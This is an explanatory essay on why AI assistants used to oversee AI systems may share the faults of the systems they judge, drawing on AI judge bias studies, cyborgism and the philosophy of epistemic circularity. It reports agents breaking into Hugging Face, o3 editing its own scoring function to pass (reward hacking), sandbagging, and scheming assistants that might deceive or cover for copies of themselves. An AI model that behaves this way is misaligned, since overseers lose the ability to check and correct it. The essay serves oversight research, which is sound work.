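# The circularity of using AI tools to help people oversee AI

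## What is the circle in using AI to help people oversee AI?

People oversee an AI system by watching what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong, and they now use other AI systems to help with much of the watching. In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI to work out how some of the company's AI agents came to break into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 records of their work, most of them very long, so the researchers used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do most of the reading. About one in twenty of the attacking agents ran on that same model, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do.

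Could the researchers believe what GPT-5.6 Sol told them? *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) divides the general problem into whether a model can tell good conduct from bad accurately and at an acceptable cost, and whether it can faithfully audit a model from its own company. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, which discusses plans to hand safety research to AI, describes the same difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem, since people would need trustworthy AI to find out which AI to trust.

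### Models, agents, transcripts and judges

A language model is a computer program that a developer trains on a large body of text to predict how a text continues, and then trains further to answer questions and follow instructions. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between using a language model as a chatbot, which talks with a user, and as an agent, which pursues a goal on its own. An agent runs in a loop, decides at each step what to do next, and uses tools such as a web browser or a program that executes code.

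An agent's run produces a transcript. It typically starts with the task instruction, followed by the agent's comments, its tool calls and their results, according to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. Many transcripts also include the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) that receives a system's output and a question about it, such as whether an answer is correct or whether an agent cheated, and returns a verdict. Researchers also call it an autograder or "LLM-as-a-judge". Among other things, they use judges to detect reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task. Hall and Thompson describe a run in which OpenAI's model o3 was given the task of building a programming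 system and edited the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass. Sandbagging, by contrast, means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test.

An overseer is a person whose job is to judge whether an AI system is safe, honest or correct, and the system being judged is the overseen system. An assistant is an AI system that the overseer uses to find, summarise or weigh evidence about the overseen system. An overseer and their assistants together make an amplified overseer. Some researchers want to create amplified overseers deliberately. Cyborgism, for example, is a 2023 proposal that researchers think together with language models while the human does all the steering. Others, like the investigators at OpenAI, use assistants because they run out of time.

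### Why people cannot do it alone

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks, possibly with the support of technology. In this framework, monitoring requires the overseer to have the relevant information, notice the signs of trouble in it, and interpret those signs correctly. Overseers fail to notice the signs when there is too much material, and fail to interpret them correctly when the material is too hard.

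The AI Security Institute ran agents built on nine models through 71 hacking exercises, which produced 6,390 samples, many with transcripts as long as a novel. Semafor estimated that the Hugging Face transcripts were as long as roughly 10,000 typical novels. Someone reading a novel a day would need about 27 years to finish them and would be reading poorly by the end, because, as Gaube and colleagues point out, people are bad at long stretches of passive monitoring.

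Reading only a sample of transcripts saves time, but CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. If one transcript in 200 contains cheating, a random sample of 50 will include none of it nearly four times in five. Keyword searches cover every transcript, but crudely. Dubois and colleagues searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find runs in which an agent had refused its task. The search caught a few cases, but reading by hand turned up clear refusals in quite different words. An overseer who has to cover all the transcripts and understand them therefore ends up using a language model.

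More staff and more time may not help when the material is too hard for the overseer. Transformer recounts that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led a safety team at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that people will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. This is a worse problem than a shortage of time, because an overseer who is short of time can still open any single transcript and check what the assistant reported about it, while one who can't understand the material can't check any of them.

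### The argument in four premises

1. Unaided people cannot judge the overseen system well enough.
2. When overseers use an assistant, their verdict depends on the assistant.
3. The assistant either is the overseen system or is likely to share its faults.
4. People can clear the assistant of those faults only by oversight of the same kind.

Therefore the amplified overseer's verdict cannot give the assurance that people wanted from it.

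This conclusion is only about assurance. A verdict reached with an AI assistant's help can be true, and it can be much more accurate than an unaided guess. But if the assistant shares a fault with the system it is checking, it passes the system as sound, just as it would if there were no fault. The overseer therefore cannot tell from a favourable verdict whether the system is sound or the assistant has the same fault.

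The verdict can depend on the assistant (premise 2) to different degrees. It depends less on an assistant that points to a suspicious page, which the overseer then reads, than on one whose summary replaces reading. But even an assistant that only points to pages determines which pages the overseer never sees.

Premise 3 reflects a practical constraint, since following a capable agent's work tends to take a capable model, and only a few companies make the most capable ones. Models may also inherit blind spots from earlier models. Transformer describes AI taking over more and more of the work of improving models, such as writing the code, building the training environments and running the evaluations, and predicts that models which shape their successors will pass on these flaws. The forecast is plausible, but the article offers no measurement of it.

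Premise 4 makes the problem circular because the overseer's verdict depends on an assistant whose own trustworthiness rests on oversight of the same kind. The overseer could examine the assistant before trusting it. But the assistant is also a language model, and if it is capable enough to be useful, its work is also long and hard to assess, so an overseer who examines it without help has the same trouble as before. A second assistant could examine the first, but then someone would have to vouch for the second.

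### Three faults an assistant may have

METR worried that its AI analysts had made errors nobody caught, that their biases had influenced the investigators' impressions, and that they might have been deceptive. The same three faults can arise in AI assistants generally, and they respond very differently to checking.

An honest error is a mistake that has nothing to do with which system is under review. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models compare pairs of answers, then showed them each pair again in the opposite order. In 55.4% of cases the judge picked a different winner. This makes the judges very unreliable, but the error does not favour any particular system, and an overseer can detect it by swapping the order. Averaging the two verdicts cancels the effect of order, but it also turns many comparisons into ties.

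Shared bias is a fault that the assistant and the overseen system both have because of common training, design or aims. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows in a simple setting how it can distort evaluation without any intention on the models' part. The study used each judge model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for other models. When the judge and another model had chosen the same wrong option, the judge counted it as right, so each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

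An assistant deceives when it gives a false or misleading report although it has what it needs to give a true one. It may do so because it is scheming, which means pursuing its own aims while hiding them from its overseers. A scheming assistant might cover for a copy of itself. From outside, a lenient verdict looks the same whether it comes from bias or from deceit. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models went easy on their own actions. They thought it unlikely that this had the same roots as deliberate collusion, but stressed that the consequences are similar.

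Suppose an assistant misses one bad transcript in ten, and the overseer adds a second assistant with the same miss rate. If their mistakes are honest and independent, both miss only one bad transcript in a hundred. If the mistakes come from a bias that the two assistants fully share, the second misses exactly what the first did, and its agreement adds nothing. If the assistants are deceptive, the one-in-ten figure may be worthless, because the overseer measured it on test cases and a deceptive assistant has reason to behave well wherever it expects a check.

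### How close the assistant is to the system

An assistant "likely to share its faults" can be anything from the overseen system itself to a small tool that an AI wrote.

A model can be biased when it oversees its own work. Khullar and colleagues had ten models rate actions such as changes to program code, either in a fresh conversation or right after the model appeared to have taken the action itself. The models rated the same actions as safer and more correct in the second arrangement. In one setting, a model became five times more likely to approve code it had written by following a planted malicious instruction. The ratings also became less accurate. The chance that a working piece of code outscored a broken one fell from 0.99 in a fresh conversation to 0.89 when the model rated its code in the same reply that contained it. Telling a model that it was the author did not by itself produce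 the bias. An overseer can therefore avoid this particular effect by giving the transcript to a fresh copy of the model, but that copy still has the same training and any blind spots the training left.

A model family is a set of models that a developer releases under one name and builds in much the same way, often in several sizes. Favouritism within a family is hard to measure because a judge that prefers its own family's answers may be right that they are better. To separate favouritism from quality, Awuni and colleagues kept the candidate fixed and changed the judge. Answers from the Yi family received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% on average from the other three judges. All four families in the study received more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Much of this difference was associated with the judges finding their own family's text easier to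 predict, though the researchers do not claim that this is the cause.

Having a second model from the same family check the judge helps a little. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), this raised a Qwen judge's accuracy from 66.5% to 74% on questions that came with a misleading appeal to authority, but a checker from a different family did better on three of the four biases compared. The models in both studies are old, and a small comparison of newer ones points the other way. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) compares scores from a GPT-5.4 judge and a Gemini 3.1 judge and finds no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. The GPT judge was harsher than the Gemini judge on descriptions that GPT had written. Because the comparison has only two judges, it shows that favouritism is not universal but not how common it is.

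Two models from the same developer need not belong to one family, yet they may share data, methods and staff. Kim and colleagues looked at cases where two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, and asked how often they choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60%, against 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. Having the same developer added only about two percentage points once the researchers had allowed for accuracy. On a second leaderboard it added nearly seven, and a shared underlying architecture added a little more than that. Most of the overlap, in other words, was already there between models from different companies. (Some of it may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, where good models would agree for a good reason.)

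So similar training may matter more than the name on the product. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles images as well as text, tended to favour later models that had inherited much of its training process. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure closeness directly from what models answer. Their starting point is a formula from earlier work:

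similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is the 9 points above chance divided by the 18 points possible, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounting for the probability each model gives to each option. Using it, they found that all nine of their judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' actual accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models grow more capable. If that trend has continued since 2025, changing the supplier of the assistant gives less independence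 than it used to.

The tie is loosest when an AI only wrote the tool. A keyword search like the one Dubois and colleagues used takes a few lines of code. If a language model writes those lines, its faults can reach the overseer only through them, for example as a word missing from the keyword list, and a person can read all of the code. A person can no longer do that when the tool has many thousands of lines.

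### Where the ways out break the argument

People who want to escape the conclusion have to reject one of the premises, and the main proposals differ in which one.

Advocates of biological enhancement want to remove the need for an AI assistant. If people could become much more capable by biological means, they might be able to judge the overseen system themselves. This would avoid all three faults, which are that an assistant can err, share a bias with the overseen system, or deceive people.

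People who propose weaker or simpler tools reject the third premise. Some propose a trusted weaker model, which overseers use as an assistant because they judge it too limited to deceive them effectively. This is mainly meant to guard against deception. The weaker model can still make unintentional errors, probably more than a stronger one would, and it can share a bias with a stronger model it is related to. Simpler tools, such as a short program that a person can read in full, are meant to be more independent of the overseen system.

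Two proposals, outside checks and gradual handover, target the fourth premise. An outside check is a test whose result does not depend on the judgement of any AI system under suspicion, such as running an agent's code to see whether it does what the agent claimed. If overseers can test their assistant this way on enough cases, they can learn about its errors and biases without asking another AI, though a deceptive assistant might still pass and misbehave later. Gradual handover would begin with AI systems weak enough for people to check unaided, and each generation that passed would then help check the next. Its advocates hold that the chain of trust leads back to human judgement, however many generations it includes.

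## What do cyborgism and similar proposals say will keep the human in charge?

Plans to make people more capable with computers long predate language models. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, proposed in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960) that people should set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. He thought the partnership might be temporary, since machines could one day out-think people without their help. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer, argued in "Augmenting Human Intellect" (1962) that a person's ability to solve complex problems depends on their tools, language, methods and training, and that researchers should improve all of these together. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, described "intelligence amplification" through computers as a possible route to superhuman intelligence, perhaps an easier one than AI.

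*Cyborgism* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong by Nicholas Kees Dupuis and the pseudonymous janus, is about speeding up alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. A central worry in the post is that a computer could have aims of its own, which Licklider and Engelbart did not have to worry much about. Dupuis and janus call the person and the model together a cyborg, provided that the person does all the steering.

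### Why not an AI research assistant?

When Dupuis and janus wrote the post, OpenAI planned to have AI research assistants do much of the work on alignment while people supervised them. Dupuis and janus thought this would work badly at first and become dangerous later. They were writing about base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further to answer questions or follow instructions. A base model drifts from its goal, becomes incoherent over a long document, and has no information about the current situation beyond the text it is given. Its mistakes also lead to more mistakes, because it continues from what it has already written.

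Developers can train these weaknesses away, but doing so gives a base model what it lacks to be an autonomous agent. Dupuis and janus therefore expected research assistants to be of little use until shortly before they became dangerous. They expected the same of an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, because to answer well it must also stick to a goal, reason through many steps and know the present state of the world. The AI judges and transcript readers that overseers use today are oracles in this sense, so cyborgism is an alternative to them and does not support using them.

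Dupuis and janus want to use the base model as a simulator, which predicts how a text will continue, whether the text is a physics lecture or an argument between pirates. On this account, a simulator can take on many characters but has no lasting aims of its own. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, tends to replace this range with a single character that has preferences. Those preferences then influence everything the user gets from the model.

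Some weaknesses of a base model become useful when a person steers it. Its tendency to wander gives the researcher many directions to choose from, and its uneven quality hardly matters when they need only one good idea in fifty. But an overseer who wants to know whether any transcript in a large set contains an attack can't discard the model's bad readings and keep the best one, because a reading that misses an attack doesn't look bad.

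### How a person steers with Loom

Loom is a program that janus built for writing with a language model. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, describe a writing interface of the same kind for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They think of the model as a generator of many parallel versions of a text. A session with Loom goes roughly like this:

1. The user writes an opening, such as half a page of a story or an imagined discussion between researchers.
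2. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Several runs from the same opening produce several different continuations.
3. Loom shows the continuations and saves each as a branch of a tree.
4. The user picks a branch. They may cut it off where it goes wrong, change a word, or add the first half of a sentence.
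5. The model continues from there, or the user returns to any earlier point and grows a different branch.

janus usually stops to choose again within a paragraph, and draws anywhere from a few continuations to more than 100 at a time. Their largest tree runs to about 10,000 pages and its longest branch to about 300, so any single path through it leaves out at least 97% of the text. They write little by hand and do most of the steering by choosing.

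Dupuis and janus say that when people think ordinarily, their preferences nudge their thoughts at many points, and these nudges add up. They say a cyborg should work the same way, except that the model produces many of the thoughts. The human is then in control "because the human is the only one steering", and not merely because they are the most powerful part of the system.

### Who decides when the model makes the options?

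Suppose the model proposes twenty continuations each time and the person picks one. After thirty paragraphs, they have picked one of 20³⁰ possible texts, or about 10³⁹. These small choices add up to a great deal of control, but the person can only choose among options the model wrote.

How much they miss depends on how often the model produces a given idea. If each continuation contains the idea with probability *p*, independently of the others, the idea is missing from all twenty with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰. An idea that appears in one continuation in 20 is missing from 36% of such batches, and an idea that appears in one in 100 is missing from 82%. Asking for 100 continuations lowers the second figure to 37%. If the model never produces the idea, more continuations won't help.

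If the model's suggestions leave out an idea, the person can notice only if they already have it in mind or come across it elsewhere. Loom lets them type the idea in but doesn't show that it is missing. A fiction writer loses only one possible story among many. But an overseer who asks for twenty explanations of an agent's odd behaviour, and gets none in which the agent was cheating, may choose carefully and still choose a wrong one.

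Loom grew out of a story janus was writing with GPT-3, in which a character began to talk about a "Loom of Time". janus steered the story towards an explanation, and one branch produced an operating manual for the device. The manual put into words the kind of interface janus had been looking for, and they later built it. janus recalls being able to steer the text anywhere without writing a word, but also says that they neither chose nor foresaw the manual, and that they could control only so many features of the text at once. So even if janus was the only participant with a purpose, much of the result came from the model. A reader commenting on *Cyborgism* similarly says it is an important truth that the human does the steering, but false as an unconditional claim, because some steering also happens inside the model's own steps.

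A person steering a model can discard bad continuations, which deals fairly well with unintended errors as long as the person can recognise them. The theory of simulators is meant to deal with deception. If a base model only predicts text and does not adjust its predictions to pursue a goal, then any gap in the continuations is an accident of training, not part of a plan. Neither steering nor the theory removes shared bias. If the training data contain little about some way in which AI systems fail, the continuations will seldom mention it, even when only the human has goals.

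One critic of the plan describes how uneven help from models could mislead a whole field. Suppose that models speed up research tenfold in directions that look promising but lead nowhere, and only twofold in directions that lead to solutions. Everyone could gain if researchers spent less time on the fast directions and more on the slow ones. But the people in the fast directions look more productive, others join them, and the rapid progress seems to confirm that these are the right directions. The field ends up going where the models help most, even though every researcher chose freely what to work on.

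### What readers objected to

One commenter thought the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person is still in control of the cyborg they have become part of. Dupuis agreed that this was important and replied that the whole point was to work out how to make systems that keep the human fully in control. This is a reasonable research aim, but it is weaker than the post's position, which makes human control part of the definition of a cyborg. Under that definition, a researcher could try to become a cyborg and have no way to tell whether they had succeeded.

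Another reader, who had worked with a model in a similar way, described a state in which there was no barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, and warned others about lost sleep and despair. janus had experienced this too and had designed interfaces to encourage it, because they thought a good interface should be invisible. janus added that seeing many continuations at once weakens the state somewhat, because it shows how arbitrary any one of them is. Loom can therefore both encourage this state and weaken it. But people who can't tell which thoughts are their own will have trouble judging whether they or the model is directing the work.

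Other people worried more about dual use, the concern that tools for alignment researchers would also help those who make AI more powerful. Dupuis and janus had already called this the weakest part of their plan. They suggested keeping some of the work secret, avoiding public demonstrations and tools that work without setup, and shutting the project down if the risks grew too great. They conceded that these barriers would probably work less well as the tools became more useful.

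A related danger is that the tools slowly turn into agents. The post compares this to making a missile more accurate. A better shape and finer sights help the person aiming it, but wind and vibration limit how accurate it can get, until an onboard computer is added to correct its course. Similarly, records of how people steer a model are good data for training a model to steer itself.

The objection that the human is a bottleneck rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much faster a job can go when only part of it speeds up. If a model takes over a share *p* of the work and does it instantly, the whole job goes at most 1/(1 − *p*) times faster. Handing over half the work doubles the speed, and handing over 90% makes it ten times faster, with the human's tenth taking up all the remaining time. One commenter doubted that cyborgism would speed up research by even 50% and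 expected agents to overtake it. The reply was that agents would eventually do so, but that nobody knows yet how far human-steered AI can go.

Limited reading time is a bigger problem in oversight, because Loom gives more to read to its user, who looks at twenty continuations to keep one. The investigators at OpenAI already had far more transcripts than they could read. Cyborgism might have helped them think about a puzzling transcript, but it would not have helped them read the rest.

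### How long human steering could last

The idea of a "cyborg period" dates from the same month as the cyborgism post and makes Licklider's expectation more precise. At first, people in a field clearly outperform AI. A cyborg period begins when people and AI have comparable but different strengths, so they do better together than either does alone. It ends when AI is so far ahead that the human contribution adds nothing or does harm. Chess and go have gone through the whole sequence. Persuasion, programming and alignment research may go through it at different times, and some fields may skip the middle stage or never reach the end. Proponents want researchers to practise working with AI early, because the most important decisions about AI may fall within cyborg periods, when people can use much of its power and still change its course.

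In chess, it is easy to tell when the cyborg period is over, because human advice starts to lose games. Oversight usually has no comparable test, because the human overseer is trying to find out which systems are safe and has no answers to check against. If an assistant did better on some set of known cases without the overseer's corrections, dropping the overseer would make the verdicts more accurate, at least on similar cases. But it would also remove the only participant whom nobody suspects of colluding with the system being overseen.

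### Tools for reasoning and group judgement

More recent proposals focus less on merging a person's thoughts with a model's. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes 19 kinds of tool that near-term AI could make possible, to help people reason and coordinate while AI develops quickly. It presents them as early sketches, not tested products. Some are for individuals, such as a program that would warn users when they are about to do something they might regret. Others would help groups find points of agreement, settle disputes or negotiate.

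The tools differ in how much they leave for a person to check. Provenance tracing would show where a claim came from, so a reader could check the source. Rhetoric highlighting would flag sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent the work they cite. A reader can check the flagged sentences but is likely to pass over the others, much like an overseer whose assistant points to suspicious pages. With "ambient superforecasting", a user would enter a question and get a probability as good as an expert forecaster's. A single number leaves the user little to examine, but once the outcomes of enough predicted events are known, anyone can count how often the forecasts were right. This outside check could also be used in Forethought's proposal for tracking people's reliability.

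People would have to trust other tools before using them. Forethought imagines neutral AI systems that use confidential information from two parties to find a bargain between them, and monitors that verify an agreement without revealing what they saw. The secrecy makes these tools valuable, but it also keeps the parties from checking the tools' work, so they would have to establish beforehand that the system is honest. Forethought proposes tests that compare AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation, but if other AI systems grade those tests, people need a reason to trust the graders.

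Group judgement can help when people make different mistakes. One of the sketches extends "community notes", which add context to misleading posts, to all kinds of content. A note appears when a large proportion of readers find it helpful, so readers decide what is shown. But if most of them had asked similar models whether the note was right, they could share the same mistakes, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than if they had judged independently.

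### Making the AI part of the self

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that people cannot make AI safe by constraining it from outside, because it is already part of how they direct their attention, reason and decide. They propose "symbiotic cognition", in which a person and an AI form one thinking unit and each limits the other. They divide the work much as Licklider did. People still set the goals, make the value judgements and interpret the context, while AI finds patterns, combines information and explores what would happen under other conditions.

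Unlike cyborgism, the proposal by Gutoreva and colleagues doesn't claim that only the human steers. They accept that AI influences people before deliberation begins, at a level that ordinary oversight doesn't reach. They warn of "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over the authority to decide what is true without reflecting on it, and of the loss of skills such as judging sources. They propose designing limits into the partnership, such as requiring the AI to justify its claims, indicate its uncertainty and draw on diverse sources. These requirements are sensible, but a biased assistant can give justifications with the same bias, and a deceptive one can make them up.

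They also suggest two ways to measure how closely a person and an AI have become coupled. One is mutual information, a statistic for how much knowing one party's decisions helps to predict the other's. It is the same in both directions, so a high value does not show whether the person leads the AI or follows it. The other is how far a person's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. This is closer to what an overseer needs to know, but a person may agree with the AI because it is right. Distinguishing such agreement from uncritical deference would require including cases where the AI is known to be wrong.

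The position paper's central proposal still needs a test of this kind. Its aim also poses a problem for oversight, because an overseer of AI has to be able to suspect their assistant, and someone who treats an assistant as part of their own mind is less likely to do so.

### From base models to trained agents

janus worked almost exclusively with base models such as OpenAI's davinci and code-davinci-002. Overseers today mostly use models that developers have trained to follow instructions, and often run them as agents. Dupuis and janus themselves held that an agent brings a new set of preferences into a person's thinking, and that these are nearly always hidden from view. People still build programs like Loom, and newer ones connect to models such as Claude and Gemini. Users of these can choose among branches as before and discard the errors they see. What they lose is the argument against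 deception, which depended on the model having no aims. It may also be harder for them to find unusual options, if training has narrowed the range of what the model will write.

Cyborgism's advice to spend a great deal of time with the models is probably the part that survives the change best. janus calls cyborgs "the most powerful human overseers" because they know a model's habits well enough to notice when it departs from them. As evidence, janus says they wrote in 2020 about why models do better when they reason step by step, two years before this was widely recognised. This is one person's testimony, and janus also says that GPT-3 had not been massively helpful to their alignment research in any direct way. Still, someone who has read thousands of pages of a model's output has knowledge that does not come from another AI's verdict, and they can use it to question what an assistant tells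 them, at least about models similar to those they know.

Dupuis has since moved towards tools in which the person's thinking comes first. LessWrong's *Cyborgism* topic page lists Pantheon, which he released with Sofia Vanhanen in 2024 as part of the same project. Users write down their thoughts as they have them, and the program adds thoughts generated by AI. Because users start with their own idea, they are no longer choosing only among the model's suggestions, although those suggestions can still steer what they think next.

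## When is it a mistake to check a source by means of itself?

People can check many of their sources of information only by using them. They test their eyes by looking at things and their memory by remembering how often it was right. If such circularity were always a mistake, nobody could know anything, and the circularity objection to AI assistants would apply just as much to eyesight. Anyone who makes that objection therefore has to explain why some circular checks are worse than others.

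Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought it ridiculous to judge a man's honesty by asking him whether he was honest, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*. Both an honest man and a liar would say yes. Reid thought it just as useless to rely on our own faculties to judge whether those faculties are reliable.

### Checking the senses with the senses

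*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) showed how hard it is to test the senses without using them. Suppose someone looks out of a window and believes there is a goldfinch outside. A second person can look too, but they also rely on eyesight. They could set up a camera, but somebody has to look at the photograph, and if another instrument reads the photograph, somebody has to read that instrument. Even if ecologists could calculate where every goldfinch must be, they would have built their theory on observations.

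Less direct arguments have the same problem. People who trust their senses can predict and control events, and different observers mostly agree about what is in front of them. Both facts would be surprising if the senses were unreliable, but people learn that a prediction came true by looking, and that others agree with them by listening. Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses information from that source. He finds it plausible that memory and reasoning are basic too.

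The simplest argument for trusting the senses is their track record. Someone lists many beliefs that people formed by looking, finds that 97% were true, and concludes that sense perception is reliable. But whoever made the list used perception to find out which beliefs were true, and so took its reliability for granted in practice. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. The argument is not logically circular, because the list contains only particular beliefs about trees and goldfinches, and the conclusion is not one of the premises.

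Alston argues that such an argument can still give someone a good reason to believe its conclusion. If seeming to see a tree ahead, with no strong reason to doubt it, is enough to make it reasonable to believe the tree is there, then people can know the items on the list before they have settled whether perception in general is reliable. The list can then support the general claim. Some philosophers say that a person also needs a good reason to think that appearances are a reliable guide. Alston replies that one could then ask for a good reason to trust this larger set of conditions, and so on without end. He thinks the demand has to stop somewhere, and sees no reason why it shouldn't stop with the original conditions.

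A circular argument can't convince anybody who truly rejects the senses, because they would reject the list as well. It also can't provide what Alston calls full reflective justification, in which a person defends every premise they used, and every premise of that defence, until no question remains. Anyone who attempts this soon has to assume what they set out to show. Alston thinks this is true of every belief, whatever its source. He says people can justify any one belief as firmly as they like, but they can't also justify everything that the justification relies on. An overseer who lacks complete assurance about an assistant is in this respect no worse off than anyone else.

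### A fuel gauge with a perfect record

Alston's defence seems to work for unreliable sources too. In a later book, which the encyclopedia quotes, he conceded that crystal-ball gazers could also argue that if gazing is reliable, its track record will show that it is. In *Externalist Responses to Skepticism*, Bergmann describes a similar objection, which he calls "anything goes", but argues that rival theories of knowledge face it too unless they lead to radical scepticism. In *Sosa's reflective knowledge*, Battaly (2012) holds that the real harm is practical, because circularity prevents people from telling reliable practices from unreliable ones and choosing accordingly. An overseer has to make this choice about AI assistants.

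The best-known example comes from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel (2000). Roxanne has never checked the fuel gauge in her car, which happens to be accurate. Every day she goes through the same steps:

1. She sees that the gauge reads, say, "full".
2. She concludes from the reading that the tank is full.
3. She notes that on this occasion the reading matched the contents of the tank.

After many days the gauge has a perfect record, and Roxanne concludes that it is reliable. Vogel called this procedure bootstrapping. He used it to argue against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Her eyesight, the gauge and her reasoning are all reliable, so a reliabilist seems bound to accept her conclusion. Vogel thought this was absurd and that reliabilism was therefore wrong.

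Stewart Cohen (2002) argued that the problem arises for any theory, not just reliabilism, that allows a source to give someone knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* sets out his version, in which a person looks at a series of coloured cards. The first card looks red, so they conclude that it is red, and therefore that it is the way it looks. They repeat this with the other cards and conclude that their colour vision is reliable, without having tested it independently. Cohen says that theories which permit this make knowledge too easy.

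Requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it doesn't solve the problem, because they would then know nothing. They can find out that the source is reliable only if they already know that some of what it tells them is true. They could learn this from a different source, but they would first need to know that the other source was reliable, and since nobody has an endless supply of sources, they would end up reasoning in a circle. Ancient sceptics knew this as the problem of the criterion. James Van Cleve (2003) argued that people have to choose between scepticism and easy knowledge, and according to the encyclopedia, nobody has a completely satisfactory solution.

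Overseers can make progress without one, because Roxanne can check her gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank, an option people don't have with their senses. Her gauge isn't a basic source in Alston's sense, and she has no excuse for relying on its readings alone to show that it is accurate. An AI assistant is like the gauge as long as people can check some of its reports themselves. It becomes more like eyesight as the material gets harder, and if people could ever learn about an AI system only through other AI systems, they would have no independent way to check it.

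### A test that could not fail

What exactly is wrong with Roxanne's procedure? Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, starts from an old idea, that an investigation which can't count against a claim can't support it either. Roxanne could predict before she began that every reading would "match". He calls this a no-lose investigation, and defines it by three conditions:

1. At the start, the investigator has no justification for the claim.
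2. They know in advance that the investigation won't give them justification for denying it.
3. They also know in advance that if the claim is true, they will end up with justification for it.

A theory of knowledge that allows all three conditions at once must be false, apart from a few special cases such as memory loss. The conditions concern what the investigator knows beforehand. Someone who drills for oil where there is oil is bound to find it, but the test is fair because they didn't know beforehand that the well wouldn't be dry.

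Titelbaum illustrates the problem with the example of a king who has heard a rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell the court about his conquests. If the jester has had any, he must tell the truth, and if he hasn't, he must make up convincing ones. The jester will obey because disobedience means death. Every story he tells happens to be true. The king has still learned nothing about whether the rumour is true, since he would have heard equally convincing stories if it were false.

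Overseers can make Roxanne's mistake without noticing. Suppose an overseer has an assistant summarise 50 transcripts, learns their contents only from the summaries, and records each summary as accurate. An excellent assistant would score 50 out of 50, and so would one that invented everything. If the overseer instead reads ten of the transcripts before opening the summaries, they may find a mismatch, and finding none is some evidence that the summaries are accurate.

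But not every self-check is bound to succeed. According to the encyclopedia, Alvin Goldman, a philosopher who did much to develop reliabilism, considered what would happen if vision were unreliable. If its errors were random, it would produce many inconsistent beliefs and people would notice. If they were systematic, the beliefs would fit together and people would go on trusting it. So checking a source against itself can expose random errors but not systematic ones. Likewise, swapping the order of two answers exposes an inconsistent AI judge, but a judge that always prefers answers in its own style, whichever comes first, passes that test.

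*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* makes a similar distinction about witnesses. Considering a witness reliable solely because he says he is would be dogmatic, but critically using a rich body of his testimony to judge his reliability need not be viciously circular. A long and detailed account gives him many chances to contradict himself. An overseer can likewise ask an assistant for details, such as the line of the transcript on which each claim rests, and check whether they are consistent. This will catch careless mistakes, but it is much less likely to catch a capable liar, who would keep the story consistent.

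### When there is already reason for doubt

Michael Bergmann (2004) instead distinguished benign from malignant circles by whether the person doubts the source. Suppose someone comes to believe that their colour vision is faulty, or seriously considers the question and can't decide. The doubt undermines everything they believe about colours from looking, so they can't use those beliefs to remove it. If they had never had the doubt, Bergmann thinks the circle could have been harmless. He later added that the justification can also fail if someone has no doubts but ought to have them.

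According to *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), Bergmann concedes that circular beliefs can't answer a person's doubts about their own faculties, but replies that people don't have such doubts and so rarely need an answer. This reply is reasonable for eyesight but a poor defence of AI assistants, since overseers have their job because people doubt whether AI systems are safe and honest. If the assistant is a copy or close relative of the system it is judging, the same doubts apply to it. An overseer who has stopped worrying about an assistant after months of use still has the problem if the original reasons for worry still hold.

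The doubt may be narrow, however. An overseer may have good reason to question a model's verdict on a copy of itself but no reason to question its count of how many transcripts mention a password. They can then use the count to check the verdict. Overseers who work out which faults they suspect, and which reports those faults would distort, can often still use much of what an assistant tells them.

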